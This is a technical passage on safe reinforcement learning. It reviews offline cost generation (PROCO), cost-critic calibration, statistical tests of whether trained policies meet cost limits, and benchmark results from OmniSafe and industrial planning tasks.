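In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generate the violations missing from the dataset. Their method, PROCO, gives a large language model a description of the safety rule and has it write a cost function stricter than the rule. PROCO then learns from the data how the robot moves, simulates short continuations of recorded states with some noise in the actions, and keeps those that end in a violation. It uses both the real and the simulated data to train a critic that predicts the worst violation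 ahead.

PROCO was tested as an addition to three existing methods, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All unsafe data was removed, except for 100 transitions per task used to check the cost function. FISOR and LSPC are built for constraints that must always hold, and CAPS was adapted to that setting. A reported cost of 1 stands for 10 per episode, so a task can count as safe despite a few violations.

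| Method | Reward / cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward / cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |

LSPC had met the limit on every task in its own paper, where the data included violations. CCAC, which trains its cost critic to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, was safe on only 3 of the 17 tasks, with an average cost of 12.55. Evidently, overestimating these costs doesn't remove the need for examples of violations in the data.

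Adding PROCO to FISOR improved safety but cut reward from 0.50 to 0.14. PROCO also relies on the few violations left in the dataset. Its cost function is meant to flag all 100 of them, and safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the checks against real data. As they put unsafe data back, PROCO stayed much safer than FISOR alone until the full dataset was restored. With the full dataset, adding PROCO still reduced cost, but FISOR alone earned more reward.

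## Checking that the limit is met

A cost critic can't show that the policy it helped to train is safe, because the policy tends to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Someone has to run the finished policy and record the actual costs.

### A procedure for judging a run

1. Before training, fix the limit, its units and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the policy.
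2. Run new episodes with that checkpoint as the robot will use it, with the same randomness, action filter and recovery controller.
3. Report the average cost with a confidence interval, the share of episodes over the limit, and the average cost of the worst episodes.
4. Report the total cost of training separately.

A checkpoint chosen for its low measured cost tends to look safer than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 27, over a limit of 25, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 21.4 on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint's cost again, using only new episodes, would remove this bias.

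Even a sensible change of checkpoint can depend on the results. In *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the OmniSafe library of safe reinforcement learning methods, off-policy methods had not broken the limit on a simulated humanoid after 1 million training steps. The library's developers suspected that the humanoid hadn't fully learned to run, so they used results from 3 million steps instead. A rule to train until the reward levels off would have settled the choice of checkpoint in advance.

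Training curves can't show on their own that a policy meets the limit, because its costs may differ in new episodes. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, compared costs in the last training epoch with costs in later tests on industrial planning tasks. They flagged differences that exceeded both 100 in absolute terms and 30 per cent. SAC-Lagrangian had such a gap on two power-system tasks.

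Training cost should be reported separately because a method can do well on one measure and worse on the other, as CAL and COX-Q did in the driving simulations.

### Average cost and worst cases

The average cost can be under the limit even if a few episodes are very costly, as in Tetteh and Fleming's example. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has no cost in 90 per cent of episodes and a cost of 200 in the other 10 per cent. Its average cost is 20, but one episode in ten costs eight times the limit.

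A short test can easily miss the bad episodes. A test of ten episodes has a 35 per cent chance of including none, which gives an average cost of zero, and a 26 per cent chance of including at least two, which gives an average of 40 or more. With 100 episodes and a measured average of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 to 32, which is too wide to show that the policy meets the limit of 25. Lowering the upper end to 25 would take about 550 episodes.

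Published averages can be just as uncertain. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of 23.9 ± 52.3 for its method on a task where a car presses buttons, with a limit of 25. The average is under the limit, but the 95 per cent interval reaches 76. The interval also extends down to −28, although the cost can't be negative, so a symmetric interval describes these results poorly.

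### What a test without failures can show

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, its chance of completing 2,000 episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^2000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0015. A test of 2,000 episodes with no failures therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.15 per cent. For other large tests with no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes.

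The driving tests in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* had 2,000 episodes and a limit equivalent to one violation per 1,000 episodes. Even with no violations, 2,000 episodes would have been too few to show at this confidence level that a policy met the limit. That would have taken about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

The calculation assumes that the test episodes resemble real use. It also applies to only one trained policy. Training again with another random seed produces a different policy, which needs its own test.

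### Testing the cost critic

To test the critic, we compare its prediction Q_C(s₀, a₀) for the start state and first action of each test episode with the total discounted cost measured in that episode, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. The gap is the average prediction minus the average measured total.

A negative gap means the critic underestimates cost. Suppose the limit in the critic's units is 2.5, the average prediction is 2.1 and the average measured total is 3.4. The gap is −1.3, and the policy breaks the limit while appearing to meet it. If the two averages were swapped, the gap would be +1.3, and the policy would meet the limit but probably give up some reward. A method such as CAL adds a safety margin on purpose, so its adjusted estimate should have a positive gap.

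Errors can also cancel out. If the critic predicts a cost of 2 everywhere, but the true cost is 0 from open floor and 4 from starts beside a hazard, the average gap can be zero. Calculating the gap separately for each kind of start reveals both errors.

With γ = 0.99, about 95 per cent of the discount weight falls on the first 300 steps, so a test from the start state barely measures costs after that. Testing from later states helps, as long as enough of the episode remains. At step 900 of a 1,000-step episode, the remaining 100 steps carry only 63 per cent of the weight. If the critic counts costs beyond the time limit, an accurate prediction from that step would look almost 60 per cent too high.

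For a policy trained offline, this test has to wait until someone lets the policy act.

### Telling the faults apart

A policy can miss its limit for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Fault | Measured cost | Multiplier | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic underestimates cost | Stays over the limit | Low or falling, if the critic sets it | The calibration gap is negative |
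| Unstable multiplier | Swings above and below the limit | Swings, with peaks after those in cost | The swings shrink when λ is fixed |
| Infeasible limit | Levels off above the limit | Keeps rising | Even the most cautious policy exceeds the limit |
| Mismatched units | Settles at a multiple of the limit | Settles | The critic is accurate, but its limit is in episode units |

With 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, the multiple in the last row is ten, as in the earlier conversion example.

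When measured cost sets the multiplier λ, a critic that underestimates cost can look like an infeasible limit. In both cases, measured cost stays too high and λ keeps rising. If the critic predicts zero cost for a dangerous action, the penalty for that action is zero even at λ = 50, so raising λ does not steer the policy away from it. The calibration gap, which is the difference between predicted and measured cost, distinguishes the two faults.

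It is hard to tell from training alone whether a limit is infeasible. On one of Ramanujam and colleagues' chemical-plant scheduling tasks, four methods all ended with a cost of 71, almost three times the limit of 25. But an optimisation solver can find a schedule that satisfies every constraint, so the limit was feasible.

*SafeRL-Kit* set a limit of 0.1 on discounted cost for its off-policy Lagrangian method, with γ = 0.99. If cost is spread evenly over a 500-step episode, this equals about 0.5 per episode. The measured cost on a speed-limit task was 7.28, about 15 times as much. The critic may have underestimated cost, the multiplier may have risen too slowly, or both. The multiplier started at zero with a learning rate of 0.00001, so with a constant predicted excess of 1, it would take 100,000 updates to reach 1. A calibration test of the critic would help to separate these explanations.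 Raising the multiplier's learning rate may not be a good solution, since higher rates could sharply reduce performance in the same experiments.

### Results on running and navigation tasks

OmniSafe compares three off-policy cost-critic methods on ten simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Its run script uses five seeds. Training lasted 3 million steps for Humanoid and the four navigation tasks, and 1 million for the rest. The table gives the average test cost and standard deviation, with averages over the limit in bold.

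| Task | DDPG-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | **33.3** ± 13.3 | **63.3** ± 46.9 | 5.7 ± 7.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 10.5 ± 14.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hopper | 15.0 ± 21.2 | **40.7** ± 31.0 | 20.2 ± 28.5 |
| Humanoid | 19.7 ± 4.1 | 10.7 ± 23.6 | 17.6 ± 6.2 |
| Swimmer | **28.3** ± 32.3 | 13.3 ± 17.6 | 22.7 ± 32.1 |
| Walker2d | **33.4** ± 20.1 | 22.5 ± 17.0 | **30.7** ± 32.3 |
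| Car, circle | 20.7 ± 28.5 | 2.3 ± 3.9 | 22.3 ± 26.2 |
| Car, goal | 17.3 ± 21.4 | **33.8** ± 31.0 | 22.7 ± 28.9 |
| Point, circle | 22.0 ± 32.8 | 7.8 ± 15.8 | 12.8 ± 19.5 |
| Point, goal | 20.3 ± 31.6 | **28.0** ± 15.8 | 19.2 ± 9.7 |

SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit only on Walker2d, DDPG-Lagrangian on three tasks and TD3-Lagrangian on four. Even in these cases, the cost was much lower than without a constraint. Plain SAC had a cost of 878 on Walker2d, and plain TD3 had 913 on Ant.

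However, many of the passes are doubtful. In 14 of the 22 results within the limit, a cost one standard deviation above the average would exceed it. For example, DDPG-Lagrangian's average of 15.0 ± 21.2 on Hopper could arise if two thirds of the costs were zero and the rest were 45.

Replacing dual ascent with a PID multiplier didn't reduce the number of failures. The three methods exceeded the limit in 11 of 30 results with PID, compared with 8 of 30 with dual ascent.

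On-policy methods did about as well with more data. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports results at the same limit after 10 million steps. Of the eight tasks in both sets of results, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit on two, and SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on one.

The extra data also mean more violations during training. *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy* (Kuznetsov) argues for off-policy methods on these grounds and reports that they had better safety metrics than on-policy methods at the same performance. Its benchmark covers six off-policy algorithms and 30 environments.

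### Results on industrial planning tasks

Ramanujam and colleagues found much worse results for off-policy methods. They used the same library and a limit of 25, but their tasks involve decisions such as when to service a compressor or switch on a power plant. The table gives the average cost over ten test episodes. SAC-PID uses a PID multiplier, and TRPO-Lagrangian is on-policy.

| Task | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC-PID | TRPO-Lagrangian |
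|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance scheduling | 11,676 | 11,461 | 11,461 | 19.9 |
| Maintenance with random failures | 11,676 | 11,521 | 8,600 | 21.4 |
| Power-plant scheduling | 108 | 153 | 42 | 9.2 |
| Grid storage | 120,440 | 0.03 | 2,122 | 0.05 |
| Blending | 32,763 | 33,597 | 33,101 | 190 |
| Chemical plant, resource model | 84 | 80 | 83 | 71 |
| Chemical plant, state model | 84 | 81 | 81 | 71 |

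TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on five of the eight tasks, SAC-Lagrangian on two, and DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-PID on one each. Of three further tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on two, and DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-PID met it on none.

The size of these costs is hard to interpret. In the maintenance tasks, the penalty for ending a repair too early or continuing it too long grows exponentially with the number of days, so one mistake of many days can account for most of the total.

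Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that old data in the replay buffer may give poor cost estimates for the current policy. Comparing the critics' predictions with measured costs would test this. The tasks are also difficult because a small change in an action can make a schedule infeasible.

A policy can meet the limit and still perform poorly. On inventory management, SAC-Lagrangian had zero cost but a reward of −14,387. TRPO-Lagrangian's reward was 7,198, and the best possible was 11,266. A simple rule that reorders a fixed quantity when stock runs low got 10,949.

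A ranking that combines reward and cost can favour a method that far exceeds the cost limit. Ramanujam and colleagues rank methods by rescaling reward and cost to between 0 and 1 and trying many weightings of the two. On maintenance scheduling, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID ranked best, although their costs were more than 450 times the limit. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can favour high-reward methods. Checking the limit before comparing rewards would have ruled out both methods.

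### Why one limit and a few seeds are not enough

The same limit can be strict on one task and mild on another. In OmniSafe's results, plain SAC has a cost of 982 on HalfCheetah and 41 on Swimmer, so a limit of 25 requires a reduction of 97 per cent on HalfCheetah but only 39 per cent on Swimmer. Spoor and colleagues found that changing the limit changed which method did best on seven of their eight tasks.

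Dividing each cost by its limit, as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) does, makes violations easier to see but doesn't make the limits equally strict. Averaging these normalised costs over tasks can hide violations. For example, costs of 0.2 and 1.6 average 0.9, which is below 1 even though one policy is 60 per cent over its limit.

With few seeds, a method that sometimes fails can look reliable. If one training run in five produces an unsafe policy, the chance that every run is safe is 51 per cent with three runs and 11 per cent with ten. The curves in the *Benchmarks* of FSRL, another library of safe reinforcement learning methods, average only three seeds.

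The versions of the code and task also affect the average cost. On a car-and-buttons task with a limit of 25, CPO's average cost was 155 in Dai et al. and 38 in Ji et al. A designer who changes the limit, the task or the code therefore has to train several new policies and test each one.
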